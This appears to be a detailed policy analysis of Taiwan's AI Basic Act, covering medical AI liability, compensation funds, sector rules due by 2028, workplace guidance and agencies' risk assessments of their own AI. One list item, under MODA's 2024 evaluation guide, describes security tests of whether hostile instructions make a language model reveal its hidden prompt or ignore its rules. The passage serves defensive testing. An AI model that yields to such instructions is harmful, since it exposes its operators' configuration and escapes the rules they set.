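The patient can't hold the hospital strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) for the treatment itself. In the late 1990s, a Taipei court applied the Consumer Protection Act's strict liability rules to a hospital after a difficult birth. Parliament responded in 2004 by amending the Medical Care Act to limit liability for treatment to intent or negligence.

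The manufacturer of an unsafe product is strictly liable, and so is the importer, which helps claimants when the manufacturer is abroad. A court may reduce the damages if the company proves that it was not negligent.

One question in a 2026 article on medical AI in the Taiwan Bar Association's journal is whether a diagnostic algorithm is a product or a service. This matters less in Taiwan than in some countries, because Article 7 of the Consumer Protection Act covers both. The manufacturer has better defences than disputing the classification. It can argue that its customer was a hospital rather than a consumer, although Article 7 also protects third parties. It can also argue that the radiologist, who made the final decision, caused the harm, or that the software was not defective. If the manufacturer stated that the software finds 94 of every 100 tumours of a given size, a buyer should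 expect six misses per 100, so one missed tumour is weak evidence of a defect.

Software that keeps learning after release is harder to judge. The law applies the standards in force when the product entered the market, but as Liao notes, this software can give different answers to the same input at different times. To show what the software would have done on the day of the scan, the patient needs the version running that day.

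Whether a hospital is public would make little difference to liability, since courts generally treat ordinary care in public hospitals as a private relationship rather than an exercise of public power. State compensation is more relevant to compulsory treatment. The State Compensation Act also makes the state liable without fault for defective public facilities, but it is doubtful whether software counts as a facility.

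The patient could instead blame the regulator for leaving the software on the market. Under the Grand Justices' Interpretation No. 469 of 1998, the state can be liable for failing to act if the law protects identifiable people and leaves the agency no choice but to act. A regulator that had received only a few complaints and was still investigating them would probably have had a choice.

### Where proof fails

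Even if somebody was careless, the patient must show that the mistake caused her injury. Suppose 20 of 100 patients like her die within five years if treated promptly, and 60 die if treatment starts 14 months later. Of those 60, 40 would have lived with prompt treatment, so if she dies, there is a two-thirds probability that the delay caused her death. But if 50 would have died even with prompt treatment, the delay explains only 10 of the 60 deaths, and her family would probably lose a claim based on her death. Taiwanese courts have differed over whether to compensate for a lost chance of survival.

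According to MODA's human rights report (數位發展部), AI does not create a legal vacuum, because existing laws continue to apply. The table above supports this, since the patient has several possible claims. Her difficulty is mainly in proving them. Liao lists developers, manufacturers, hospitals, doctors and the companies that maintain a system as possible causes of the same injury, and each can blame the others. Courts can ease the burden of proof when the ordinary rule would be clearly unfair, but a patient can't know in advance whether they will.

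The law also has a gap when everyone has done their job. If the software performed as approved, the radiologist looked carefully, and the hospital maintained the system, an injured patient bears the loss herself. Patients already face this problem without AI, which raises the question of whether AI injuries deserve special treatment.

### Fault, strict liability, funds and insurance

Article 17 leaves the choice of scheme open. Its word for compensation is 補償, which in Taiwanese law usually means payment that does not depend on wrongdoing, as opposed to 賠償 (damages). Liao interprets the article as allowing for no-fault compensation or compulsory liability insurance. A ministry could not create either by itself, because new levies, insurance duties and changes to the burden of proof need a statute.

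**Fault liability** makes people pay only when their carelessness causes harm. It needs no new institution, and doctors and insurers already know how it works. Parliament could make it fairer to patients, for example by requiring companies to keep logs and presuming fault if the logs are missing. Patients would still get nothing for an accident that was nobody's fault.

**Strict liability** puts the cost on the company that designs the system, which can improve it and spread the cost over all its customers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products released after 9 December 2026, moves in this direction. It expressly treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Taiwan could adopt both rules by amending the Consumer Protection Act. The main objection is that foreign suppliers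 might raise prices or avoid such a small market. A patient would also still receive no compensation if the software was as safe as people could reasonably expect.

**A compensation fund** can pay injured people without anyone having to decide who was to blame. Taiwan has had one for medicines since 2000 under the Drug Injury Relief Act. Drug companies pay a levy, and the fund compensates for death, disability or serious illness caused by the proper use of a lawful drug. It does not cover medical devices.

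Some invented figures show what a similar fund for AI might cost. If hospitals use AI on 200,000 scans a year and ten patients suffer serious harm, payments averaging NT$2 million would total NT$20 million, or NT$100 per scan, before administrative costs. That seems affordable, but a fund gives companies little reason to improve their products unless the levy rises with the harm their products cause. It also treats similar patients differently, since someone whose tumour a doctor missed without AI would get nothing.

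**Compulsory insurance** makes sure money is available when a small company or a foreign supplier can't pay, but it does not by itself decide who is liable. Taiwan's compulsory car insurance goes further and pays injured people regardless of the driver's fault, with a separate fund for victims of uninsured or unidentified vehicles. Insurers have decades of accident data for cars but very little for medical AI, so early premiums would be partly guesswork.

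For medicine, Liao recommends that doctors answer for their decisions, manufacturers for their products and hospitals for how they use those products, with insurance covering all three. A fund paid for by government, hospitals and industry would cover cases where nobody was at fault or responsibility was too hard to assign. This model is sensible for rare but severe injuries. It would suit the recruitment tool much less well, because a rejected applicant already knows which employer to sue and mainly lacks evidence. Shifting the burden of proof would help the applicant more. The Gender Equality in Employment Act already does this for sex discrimination once an applicant has made the claim plausible.

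### What MODA's tests can prove

Under Article 5, MODA and other agencies must provide or recommend tools and methods for evaluating AI, so that sector authorities can make their findings. The agencies must consult interest groups, industry, academics, civil groups and legal experts as they develop these tools and methods.

Much of the evaluation system is older than the Act. MODA launched the AI Evaluation Center in December 2023, according to *Day 15：台灣 AI 治理制度地圖* (熊熊工程師, 2026), an engineer's blog post about the institutions involved. Since October 2024, the Industrial Technology Research Institute has run the center's test laboratory, which tests products, starting with language models, and writes test reports. Since November 2024, the National Institute of Cyber Security has checked those results and written evaluation reports, so the laboratory does not judge its own work.

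MODA's draft evaluation guide of March 2024 (數位發展部) shows what such tests involve. It is voluntary and names ten qualities to evaluate: safety, explainability, resilience, fairness, accuracy, transparency, accountability, reliability, privacy and security. It describes automated tests for only five of them, and only for language models:

- **Accuracy:** whether the model uses vocabulary typical of Taiwan.
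- **Reliability:** whether it picks out the right keywords from a short text and copes with wrong or misplaced characters.
- **Security:** whether hostile instructions can make it reveal its hidden prompt or ignore its rules.
- **Privacy:** whether its answers contain anything in the format of an identity, telephone or credit card number.
- **Fairness:** whether its answer changes when the tester swaps a personal trait, such as age, religion or pregnancy.

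These tests can reveal definite faults, such as printing identity numbers, which is a problem whatever the model's other results. Passing is weaker evidence. A model that passes all 300 security tests could still have a true failure rate as high as about 1%. A hospital that sends it 20,000 similar requests a year could then see about 200 failures. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real requests, and according to the guide, results from a controlled setting may differ from actual use.

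The results also apply only to the version and settings that the laboratory tested. In the case of the missed tumour, a test report could help the manufacturer show that it followed the standards of the time, or help the patient show that the manufacturer knew of a weakness. The report could not establish why the software missed the tumour. The accuracy test in the 2024 guide would be irrelevant because it checks Taiwanese vocabulary, which does not affect how software reads scans.

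Sector authorities should be careful with the guide for other reasons too. It was written for the five industries that MODA oversees: information, telecommunications, broadcasting, cybersecurity and internet services. The health ministry, for example, would need separate tests for diagnostic tools, with scans from Taiwanese patients and from the machines local hospitals use. The guide also borrows four risk tiers from a draft of the EU AI Act. MODA dropped that approach in its 2026 framework, so a use on the guide's high-risk list, such as credit scoring, is not automatically high-risk under the AI Basic Act.

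### The position in December 2026

As far as public sources show, no sector authority had formally classified any use as high-risk under the Act by early December 2026, and no bill on liability for high-risk AI had appeared. The 2027 work plan of MODA (數位發展部) still lists reviewing and adapting the rules for AI in key fields as a task.

Without a formal finding, no product appears to need an Article 5 warning yet. The duty to settle liability has no deadline of its own, but Article 18 gives the government two years to make rules where no law applies, so January 2028 is the natural deadline for this work as well. Liao notes that the Act also leaves open whether medical AI already on the market will have to go through approval again under the new rules.

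## Writing sector rules by January 2028

Article 18 gives the government two years, until mid-January 2028, to bring its laws and administrative measures into line with the AI Basic Act. Every authority, including city and county governments, must review the rules it administers. If a rule or measure conflicts with the Act, or if no law covers the matter, the authority must make, amend or repeal the rules and improve its practice by that deadline.

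In the text from the Presidential Office (總統府), authorities must "complete" (完成) this work, so a draft is not enough. The Chinese term for making rules, 制(訂)定, covers both statutes and regulations because it combines the verb for enacting the first with the verb for issuing the second. A ministry that needs a statute could therefore send parliament a bill on time and still miss the deadline, because it can't make parliament pass the bill.

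Under Article 16, sector authorities write risk-based rules as needed to manage risk. Article 18 does not require a separate AI rule for every field, and a ministry may decide that its current laws are adequate. But the Act does not require the ministry to publish that decision, so outsiders can't tell whether it checked its laws and found no problem or never checked. A public list of the laws reviewed, with a result for each, would solve this with little effort.

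Premier Cho Jung-tai repeated the January 2028 deadline at a cabinet meeting on 21 May 2026. According to the Taipei Times, he wanted measures that cover "at least" management-level employees. Neither Article 16 nor Article 18 contains such a limit, so an authority should not base its plans on it.

### If an authority misses the deadline

The Act names no sanction, and authorities can keep filling gaps by interpretation. But interpretation can't create a new fine, licence or duty for companies, so a missed deadline does the most harm in fields that need one.

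The pressure to finish on time is mainly political. The premier can press ministers, and under the constitution the Control Yuan can propose corrective measures to the cabinet and its ministries. Parliament can question ministers, attach resolutions to the budget and freeze part of a ministry's money. A committee did all three on 2 December 2026 when it reviewed the labour ministry's 2027 budget, as 報新聞's *薪資揭露修法草案年底前公布 勞動部AI指引12月中出爐* (2026) reports. It turned a proposal on AI at work by Lin Shu-fen (林淑芬), a DPP legislator, into a budget resolution. It also froze NT$1 million of the ministry's funds for labour conditions and equal employment, on a proposal from another legislator who wanted a bill on pay disclosure. The sum is small, but the minister did give dates for both the AI guidance and the bill.

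### Progress in each field

Lawyers expected the Act to lead to further legislation. In *AI Basic Act*, Tseng thought new laws and regulations were likely as MODA developed its risk framework. Chang reads the Act as pushing sector authorities to start work on operative laws (作用法), which give agencies powers and impose duties on others. In the five fields below, authorities had relied on guidance and programmes.

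| Field | Document and date | Legal status | Main content | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast news | Guidance from the National Communications Commission (NCC), 10 June 2026 | Not binding | Labels on AI content, human checks, records | Does not cover social media or newspapers |
| Medicine | Health ministry guidance on generative AI, reported on 2 June 2026 | Not binding | Six risks; openness about the supply chain | Covers only generative AI |
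| Finance | Guidelines from the Financial Supervisory Commission (FSC), June 2024 | Not binding | Six principles, applied throughout a system's life | Older than the Act and the risk framework |
| Education | AI Talent Ark programme, outlined in May 2026 | Policy programme | Teacher training and AI in classrooms | Promotes AI without setting limits on it |
| Workplace | Guidance from MODA and the labour ministry, due on 15 December 2026 | Not yet issued; no penalties planned | A person makes the final decision | Text not public |

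The NCC and the health ministry published their guidance before MODA issued the final risk framework in July. Both should now check their guidance against the final list of risks, which includes AI agents.

**Broadcasting.** Guidance from the NCC, which regulates radio and television, asks broadcasters to disclose AI-generated content in news clearly and consistently, according to Focus Taiwan's *Broadcast media regulator issues guidelines on AI-generated content* (2026). The technology news site iThome reports that the guidance also asks broadcasters to have people review AI content, fact-check third-party material, and keep records of how they used AI and who approved the result.

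The NCC linked the guidance to the part of Article 16 on helping industries write their own guidelines. The same article requires authorities to write risk-based rules where needed, and advice to broadcasters does not obviously meet that duty.

An older statute, the Satellite Broadcasting Act, gives the guidance some indirect force. It lets the NCC fine a channel up to NT$2 million if the channel fails to check the facts in its news and this harms the public interest. If a channel showed an AI-generated video of a collapsed dam as real, for example, the NCC could not punish it for the missing label itself. But the NCC could ask how the channel had checked the video, and a channel with no records would find it hard to defend itself. Neither the guidance nor the statute helps with the same video on social media, where much of the harm from deepfakes occurs.

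**Medicine.** AI that counts as a medical device already falls under binding rules, because a company needs a licence to sell it. The Food and Drug Administration, part of the health ministry, set up an office for smart devices in 2021. By October 2025 it had written 21 guides to the review process and helped 28 Taiwanese products reach the market, according to iThome.

The 2026 guidance covers generative AI, which hospitals often use for tasks that may fall outside device law. For example, a program that drafts discharge summaries does not diagnose anyone, but a patient could die if a summary left out a drug allergy. Article 67 of the Medical Care Act already requires hospitals to keep clear, accurate and complete records, so the hospital would be responsible for the omission even if the program made it. The guidance could help prevent such errors, and its emphasis on the supply chain is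 sensible because a hospital may not know which company's model runs inside the software it buys. The ministry could strengthen the guidance without a new statute by adding parts of it to its hospital accreditation standards.

**Finance.** The FSC supervises banks, insurers and securities firms. It published six principles for AI in October 2023 and turned them into detailed guidelines in June 2024. The principles are governance and accountability, fairness and human-centred values, privacy and customers' interests, robustness and security, transparency and explainability, and sustainability. They cover most of Article 4 of the Act. The guidelines cover an AI system from planning and data collection to testing and use, as well as outside suppliers.

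The 2024 guidelines and the AI Basic Act differ mainly in who assesses risk and what they consider. Under the guidelines, a bank assesses the risk of its own system based on how much personal data the system uses, how independently it acts and whether customers have a remedy. Under the Act, the FSC must decide whether a use is high-risk without considering safeguards. It could therefore still classify a loan-scoring model as high-risk if the bank had rated the model low-risk.

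The FSC is also better placed than most authorities to write binding rules. Article 45-1 of the Banking Act already lets it regulate banks' internal controls, so it could make parts of the guidelines compulsory for banks without new legislation.

**Education.** The AI Talent Ark programme aims to create AI learning environments and train teachers from different subjects. According to the Taipei Times, Cho said the programme should encourage primary and secondary school teachers to use AI for teaching and assessing pupils, and should also teach pupils to use AI responsibly.

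The plan to use AI for assessment also needs limits, because MODA's March report on children listed uncritical use of AI grading as a risk. The education ministry already regulates how schools assess pupils under the National Education Act. It could use those regulations to require a teacher to confirm every grade that counts and to allow pupils to ask for a person to re-mark their work. Admissions deserve similar attention because MODA includes them in its examples of serious discrimination.

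Other ministries also have guidance that predates the Act. In August 2025, the culture ministry published advice on generative AI for artists and cultural businesses, including on the risks of breaching copyright, fair trade and consumer law.

### The workplace guidance

MODA and the labour ministry missed their announced October 2026 date for issuing their guidance. On 2 December, Labour Minister Hung Sun-han (洪申翰) told legislators that the two ministries would publish it together in mid-December, and an official gave the date as 15 December. The ministry was then asking interested parties to check it one last time, according to 報新聞.

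The labour ministry had begun planning the guidance by June, when Hung told European Union officials that it would cover discrimination and openness towards workers. In October, Deputy Minister Hou Yi-hsiu said it would cover subjects including hiring, appraisal, monitoring, safety and choosing whom to lay off, Yam News reported. Hou expected companies to turn the guidance's principles into internal policies.

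By December the guidance had the provisional title "Guidelines for Businesses on Adopting and Using AI" (事業單位導入及使用人工智慧指引), according to SETN's *企業導入AI可能無意間觸法 勞動部最新指引出爐日曝* (2026). In September, a Kaohsiung city councillor had cited a title that also mentioned protecting workers' rights. The change of title is weak evidence of a change in content, but Hung described the main purpose as helping employers use AI without breaking existing law. His central principle was that a person must make the final decision.

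Until the text appears, employers have to work from that principle and the current statutes:

- **Hiring.** The Employment Service Act's ban on demanding private information unrelated to the job covers psychological tests, credit records and plans to have children. An AI interview tool that infers personality from an applicant's voice could raise the same problem as a written personality test.
- **Monitoring.** The Personal Data Protection Act requires a specific purpose and limits collection to what that purpose needs. Software that records deliveries to plan routes is easier to justify than software that also tracks drivers during their breaks.
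- **Dismissal.** Article 11 of the Labour Standards Act lists the grounds on which an employer may dismiss someone with notice, such as business losses or clear inability to do the job. A low score from an AI system is not one of them. At most it is evidence, which the employer would have to explain in court.

The principle of a final human decision needs more detail to be useful. In the earlier example, the recruitment tool automatically rejected 870 of 1,000 applicants. If "final decision" refers only to the person the company hires, the employer can keep rejecting applicants this way. If it includes rejections, a recruiter who spends one minute on each rejected CV needs 14.5 hours to review them all. Some employers would approve the list unread. The guidance should therefore state which decisions need review, what the reviewer must look at and how often reviewers change the result.

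At the hearing, Lin Shu-fen raised the risks of biased hiring and intrusive monitoring and asked the ministry to keep reviewing the guidance after publication. Hung agreed that it would need continuous revision because the technology changes quickly.

### Workers under Article 15

Article 15 of the Act, which deals with labour more broadly, begins with a duty to use AI actively to secure workers' rights. For example, an inspectorate could use AI to identify employers whose payroll records suggest unpaid overtime, and inspect them first.

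The clearest activity so far concerns workplace safety. On 4 November 2026, the labour ministry held a workshop with officials and experts from six other members of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) and two international union federations. They discussed AI that identifies hazards, monitors working conditions and predicts accidents, according to 報新聞's *勞動部辦APEC工作坊 6經濟體交流AI預防職場風險經驗* (2026). Taiwan's safety administration and the state oil company, CPC, presented their own cases. Deputy Labour Minister Li Chien-hung (李健鴻) warned that such tools can also lead to surveillance and automated decisions about workers, and that small firms may need help to use them. For example, a camera that detects missing helmets can also time workers' toilet breaks. Participants shared useful experience, but the workshop did not create any new protections for workers.

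The second paragraph of Article 15 requires the government to close the skills gap that AI creates, raise participation in work, protect economic security and put decent work into practice. In July 2026, Digital Minister Lin Yi-jing (林宜敬) said that AI was affecting some white-collar jobs first. The Central News Agency reported that the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) responded with guidelines for recognising skills in using AI tools and developing models. The cabinet's version 3.0 also includes knowledge of AI governance. The guidelines give employers, job sites, trainers and certification bodies a common standard, which makes certificates easier to compare but does not cover the cost of training or time off work.

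Kaohsiung, in southern Taiwan, shows how hard it is to measure progress locally. The city's labour bureau counted seven AI-related training courses from 2024 to 2026, in areas including marketing, video and automation. In one 2025 course on AI marketing and data analysis, 92% of participants had a job within three months. But councillor Cheng Meng-ju (鄭孟洳) pointed out in 報新聞's *AI改變企業徵才條件 鄭孟洳要求高雄勞工局3個月內提出「AI勞工轉型方案」* (2026) that the bureau's data did not include what jobs they got or whether they used their new skills. The figure also does not account for how many would have found work without the course.

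The bureau's list of shortages included algorithm development, software design, smart manufacturing and automatic control. A short marketing course is unlikely to prepare someone for most of these jobs. On 10 September, Cheng asked the bureau to redesign its courses and its measures of success within three months, citing Article 15 and the local government's role under Article 2. She also proposed evening and weekend courses for working people. These would be built around a real task from their job, and the trainer would visit a month later. The bureau's director promised to work towards this.

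**People who lose their jobs.** The third paragraph requires the government to help people who become unemployed because of AI use find work that suits their abilities. It does not create a separate benefit for them. Whatever the cause of dismissal, a worker who qualifies for employment insurance gets 60% of their insured pay for up to six months, or up to nine months if they are 45 or older.

These people are hard to identify. A translation agency might lose clients to AI and dismiss half its staff without using any AI itself. Another company might blame AI for cuts it had already planned. Graduates who never get a first job because a company uses AI for junior work don't appear in dismissal figures. Cheng similarly argued that the effects of AI may begin with a new requirement in a job advertisement.

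Under Article 33 of the Employment Service Act, employers generally have to notify the local authority ten days before a layoff and give the reason. The labour ministry could add a question about AI to the form so that the government learns more from these notices. Article 24 of the same act lets the ministry extend special help in finding work to more groups, so it could include workers displaced by AI without a vote in parliament. But it may be fairer to offer the same help to everyone who needs a new occupation, since a factory worker whose employer moves abroad has much the same problem.

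### Guidance, regulation or statute

| Tool | Force | Parliament's role | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Companies may refuse to follow it | None | Weeks or months |
| Regulation | Binds companies within the limits of the statute that authorises it | Receives it afterwards and can reject it if it conflicts with a statute | Usually months |
| Statute | Can create fines, licences, rights and liability | Must pass it | From two months to many years |

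Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must stop giving guidance to a company that clearly refuses it, and may not treat the company worse for refusing. A judge may still consider the regulator's advice when deciding whether an employer or a hospital took reasonable care.

The ministry normally publishes a draft regulation for 60 days of comments. After issuing the regulation, it sends a copy to parliament. If legislators find that the regulation conflicts with a statute or covers something that requires a statute, they can tell the ministry to correct it within two months. If the ministry does not, the regulation lapses.

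Taiwan can sometimes pass statutes quickly. The cabinet approved an anti-fraud bill in May 2024, and parliament passed it in July. Among other duties, the law requires online advertisements to disclose deepfakes and AI-generated images of people. Unlike guidance, it can be enforced with fines. In May 2025, MODA fined Meta NT$1 million under the law because some advertisements lacked required information about who was behind them.

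Hung favors guidance because ministries can revise it as the technology changes. This is a good reason to keep technical details, such as test methods, out of statutes. It is a much weaker reason to leave out basic duties, such as telling applicants that AI will screen them or keeping a record of the results, because those duties will probably be just as useful in ten years. At the same hearing, Hung promised to publish a bill by the end of December to amend the Employment Service Act on pay disclosure. That act also contains the ban on hiring discrimination, so the ministry could use the same bill to require disclosure of AI screening.

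Guidance alone may not satisfy Article 18 either. Where no law applies, the article requires 法規, which ordinarily means statutes and regulations, and it mentions administrative measures separately. Guidance is enough if the law is adequate and officials only need to explain it or improve their practice, but an authority that has found a gap only a binding rule can fill needs more than guidance.

Parliament has only two full regular sessions left to pass statutes before the deadline, because these sessions run from February to May and from September to December. Taiwan also elects a new parliament in January 2028. Bills that the outgoing parliament has not passed lapse when its term ends on 31 January, so a ministry that sends a bill in late 2027 could have to start again.

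The AI Basic Act took 18 months to go from the NSTC's public draft to promulgation. At that pace, a bill would have needed a public draft by July 2026 to meet the January 2028 deadline. The last stage alone, from MODA's takeover of the bill to the final vote, took ten months, so a bill that needed only that long would have to be started by about March 2027. A regulation under an existing statute could start a few months later.

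### The precedent of 2005

The Indigenous Peoples Basic Act had a similar deadline. The president promulgated it on 5 February 2005, and Article 34 gave authorities three years to amend, make or repeal laws in line with the Act's principles. The article included no sanction for missing the deadline.

| Follow-up rule | Date | Compared with February 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Act protecting Indigenous traditional creations | December 2007 | On time |
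| Regulation on consultation and consent | January 2016 | Almost 8 years late |
| Indigenous Languages Development Act | June 2017 | More than 9 years late |
| Consultation duty in the Mining Act | June 2023 | More than 15 years late |
| Acts on Indigenous land and on self-government | Not passed by February 2025 | At least 17 years late |

Even the law that met its deadline was of limited use at first, because the government did not issue the regulation for carrying it out until 2015. Anyone checking the AI deadline should therefore ask both whether parliament has passed a new law and whether people can use it.

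The need for a parliamentary vote does not explain all of the delay, since the executive could issue the consultation regulation alone and still took almost eight years longer than the law allowed. The slowest changes affected land, mining and political power, where Indigenous rights conflicted with the interests of other ministries, companies and landowners. The 2008 deadline also fell between a parliamentary election in January and a presidential election in March, much as the AI deadline coincides with the 2028 elections.

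Parliament added the clause on interpreting older laws in line with the basic law only in 2015, seven years after the deadline. The AI Basic Act has had such a clause from the start.

AI rules may arrive sooner than the Indigenous land laws, because companies also want to know what the law requires and the disputes are newer. The precedent is most worrying for rules that need a statute, involve several ministries and impose costs on an industry, as the liability rules under Article 17 probably will. Even the workplace guidance, which needed no vote and carries no penalties, was at least six weeks late.

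## Assessing the government's own use of AI

Article 19 governs the government's own use of AI. In the text from the Presidential Office (總統府), a government body that uses AI for its work or services must assess the risks, plan how to respond, and adopt usage rules or internal controls that suit the work. This is the most direct duty in the Act, because an agency can carry it out without a new statute or any company's cooperation.

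Article 19 has no exception for low-risk uses, so it covers a clerk's translation tool as well as a system that helps decide who gets a benefit. It also covers systems that agencies adopted before 2026. An agency that buys a system still uses it, so it can't leave the assessment to the supplier.

A system can need careful assessment even if it makes no decisions. The Judicial Yuan's courtroom software turns speech into a written record. MODA puts the software's accuracy at over 90% for Mandarin and English and over 85% for Taiwanese. If accuracy is measured per word, a 1,000-word statement could contain up to 100 errors in Mandarin and 150 in Taiwanese. A missing "not" could matter in a trial, and witnesses who speak Taiwanese face more errors. The software also plays back the recording, which is a good safeguard if somebody compares it with the text.

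Article 19 does not specify who must do the assessment, how often to repeat it or whether to publish it. It also does not explicitly require an assessment before first use, although an agency would need to identify risks before they cause harm in order to plan for them.

### The premier's timetable

The Act sets no deadline for this work, but Premier Cho set two on 21 May 2026. According to the Taipei Times, he told agencies at all levels to complete a risk assessment by July and to put internal control rules in place within a year, or by May 2027 if the year runs from the announcement.

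There appears to be no public count of the agencies that met the July deadline, and no agency appears to have published its assessment. Agencies may well have completed assessments without publishing them, which the Act allows. Anyone can request a copy of an assessment under the Freedom of Government Information Act. The agency has 15 days to decide, which it can extend by another 15. It may withhold drafts and other papers that precede a decision, but it would be hard to describe the finished assessment of a system already in use as a draft.

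The July deadline left agencies little time to check their systems against the risks listed in MODA's risk framework, which came out only that month. A single deadline also can't cover systems that agencies adopt later. Article 19 refers to "the government" without limiting it to the executive, but the premier has no authority over the courts or parliament.

### The 2023 guidelines and the 2026 handbook

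Agencies already had some guidance. In August 2023, the NSTC briefed then-premier Chen Chien-jen on draft guidelines for generative AI, according to *Cabinet approves draft guidelines for use of generative AI by Executive Yuan* from PDIS, which was a government team for digital innovation. The cabinet issued the ten-point guidelines that October.

MODA's *Public Sector AI Playbook* (公部門人工智慧應用參考手冊) covers other kinds of AI as well. The trial version dates from December 2024. MODA tested it for a year and revised it in response to practical feedback, according to a notice that Southern Taiwan University of Science and Technology passed on to its staff. The final version is dated 28 January 2026. It is a reference that agencies don't have to follow.

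| Question | Cabinet guidelines, 2023 | MODA's handbook, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What may officials enter? | No confidential or personal information, and nothing the agency has not agreed to make public. A closed model on the agency's own equipment may handle some of this after a security check. | No personal or confidential information in public tools or outside services connected to the agency's systems. As little sensitive data as possible for training. |
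| Who checks the output? | The official in charge of the matter, who makes the final judgment. Unconfirmed output can't be the sole basis for a decision. | A person, especially before the system sends a letter or changes a record. Officials should form their own view before they consult the tool. |
| What should the agency record? | No specific requirement | The purpose, data sources and versions of each model, and a list of all AI systems with their owners and risks |
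| What should it disclose? | That it used generative AI, where appropriate | When people are dealing with AI, and which content AI produced |

Under the guidelines, officials must write confidential documents themselves, without generative AI. Agencies must also ask their contractors to pay attention to the guidelines.

One of the ten points says that agencies "may" (得) adopt usage rules or internal control measures for generative AI. The second paragraph of Article 19 uses nearly the same words but changes "may" to "shall" (應) and covers all AI. An agency that adopted such rules or measures in 2023 can build on them, but must still cover its other AI systems, such as software that predicts demand or recognises images.

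The main gap in both documents is record-keeping for individual cases. MODA advises agencies to plan how they will check usage logs, but none of the handbook's checklist items requires a case file to show what the AI recommended and whether the official changed it. Without that record, nobody can later establish how much the tool influenced a decision. This is even harder to establish with public chatbots. MODA acknowledges that an agency can barely monitor tools that staff log in to on their own, and can do little more than issue rules for these tools or ban them.

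### A tool that screens welfare applications

Suppose a city receives 10,000 applications a year for low-income support. It wants a tool, trained on past decisions, that marks each application "clear" or "doubtful". Officials would approve the clear ones after a quick look and examine the doubtful ones closely.

The assessment should begin with whether the city needs AI. In the handbook, MODA warns agencies against adopting AI for its own sake and tells them to consider ordinary software too. Comparing a household's income with a legal limit is arithmetic that ordinary software does without error, so the city should use that software for the calculation and use AI, if at all, only to choose which applications need a closer look.

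Tax records can be more than a year old, so a person who lost their job last month may still appear to have a salary. Records also show family relationships, but not whether relatives support each other. The Public Assistance Act counts the income of certain relatives, but after a home visit, a city may exclude a relative who does not support the applicant. A tool that uses only the records would probably mark a woman's application as doubtful because she has a well-paid son, even if she hasn't heard from him in ten years.

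The city then needs to measure the tool's errors. In a trial, officials decide a sample of applications without seeing the tool's marks, and the city compares their decisions with the marks. Suppose the results, scaled up to a full year, are as follows.

| | Eligible | Not eligible |
|---|---|---|
| Marked clear | 5,400 | 1,200 |
| Marked doubtful | 600 | 2,800 |

The tool is right in 82% of cases, but it wrongly marks 600 eligible households as doubtful. Suppose 500 of the 6,000 eligible households are Indigenous, and the tool marks 100 of them (20%) as doubtful, compared with 500 of the other 5,500 (9%). The equal opportunity gap, a measure in MODA's handbook, compares how often a model correctly recognises qualified people in different groups. Here the rates are 80% for Indigenous households and 91% for the others. This could happen if the tool treats a distant registered address as grounds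 for doubt, which would count against people who moved to the city for work.

Human review will correct these errors only if officials are willing to disagree with the tool. They should approve about 600 of the 3,400 doubtful applications, or 18%. If they approve only 34, or 1%, they are mostly following the tool, and 566 eligible households get no money. A quick look may also miss the 1,200 ineligible households that the tool marked clear.

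The city should base its planned responses on these findings. It could stop the tool from using addresses and require an official to read the whole file before refusing anyone. Each month, a second official could decide 50 randomly chosen applications without seeing the marks. A named manager should have the power to switch the tool off if the gap between groups does not shrink, and the city should keep enough trained staff to work without it.

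The handbook also includes a real system with the opposite purpose, in which the interior ministry combines more than 150 million records from different agencies to find the 1% of older people who most need help with housing or care. The system issues no refusals, so someone wrongly left off its list has nothing to appeal against and may never find out. Its assessment should therefore include visits to some people who just missed the list.

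### Signs of a box-ticking assessment

| Subject | Sound assessment | Box-ticking |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | States the current delay and compares AI with ordinary software | "Improves efficiency" |
| Accuracy | Counts both kinds of error, for each group | "82% accurate" |
| Human review | Reports how often officials overrule the tool | "A person makes the final decision" |
| Responsibility | Names a manager who can stop the system | "The agency is responsible" |
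| Timing | Finished before launch, with a date for the next review | Finished after launch, with no further date |
| Result | Changes the system or limits its use | Approves the original plan unchanged |

Identical wording from several agencies is another bad sign, since a tax office and a hospital do not face the same risks.

The checklists in MODA's handbook make it too easy to mark items as done without doing the work. They have 94 items, each with the answers "done", "not done" and "not applicable". The form has a line for details after "not done" and "not applicable" but not after "done", so ticking "done" for every item is the quickest way to complete it. An agency could require staff to enter evidence, such as a test result or file name, in the separate comments column.

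The handbook also contains a broken reference. MODA refers officials planning an audit to section 1.5 for information on the challenges of using AI. The trial version had a section on these challenges, but section 1.5 of the final version only repeats the seven principles in Article 4. Officials can find more useful material in the checklists on ethics and data security.

In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Internal review and next steps* requires legal review of any government use of AI rated medium or high risk. The agency using the AI must revisit the legal advice if the use changes significantly, even if a reviewer recommended the change. Taiwanese agencies could improve their own assessments by adopting the same rule, because a supplier's update can invalidate earlier test results.

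### Cities and counties

Article 19 also applies to local governments, which probably have more at stake than many ministries because they decide welfare applications. The cabinet wrote its 2023 guidelines for itself and its agencies, but other public bodies may use them as a model. Taipei City issued its own guidelines on 9 September 2024. They cover risks, responsibility and legal compliance, and include a flowchart and checklist for staff.

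Taichung, in central Taiwan, still had no such rules in August 2026. The anti-corruption office of the city's housing department had used Google's Gemini to make a publicity image that included China's national emblem. On 17 August, four councillors questioned the city government about its use of AI. One of them, Huang Shou-ta (黃守達), blamed the mistake on a lack of repeated checks, Yam News reported. He said that city offices widely used generative AI for graphics, leaflets and press releases without clear rules on what they could use it for, who had to approve the result and who was responsible for errors.

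The councillors asked for a list of permitted and banned uses, risk levels, and human review and disclosure for public material. Huang also wanted the city to survey how each department uses AI and to provide official accounts, so staff don't have to pay for subscriptions themselves. Official accounts would help with the monitoring problem in MODA's handbook, since the city could keep logs for them. Another councillor, Chang Yu-yen (張玉嬿), warned that AI can mix up statutes, legal interpretation and administrative practice and give a plausible but wrong answer.

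The head of the city's digital bureau promised an initial plan by the end of October and final rules by the end of the year. Even on that schedule, the rules would come months after the premier's July date for risk assessments. A second person looking at the image would probably have spotted the emblem, so simple rules may be enough for leaflets, but they would not be enough for a welfare tool, whose errors show up only when somebody compares many cases.

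### Challenging a decision

An applicant whom the city refuses after AI screening has the same remedies as any other refused applicant. The refusal is an administrative decision, so under the Administrative Procedure Act the written notice must give the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and the way to appeal. The fact that the system marked the application as doubtful would not be an adequate reason.

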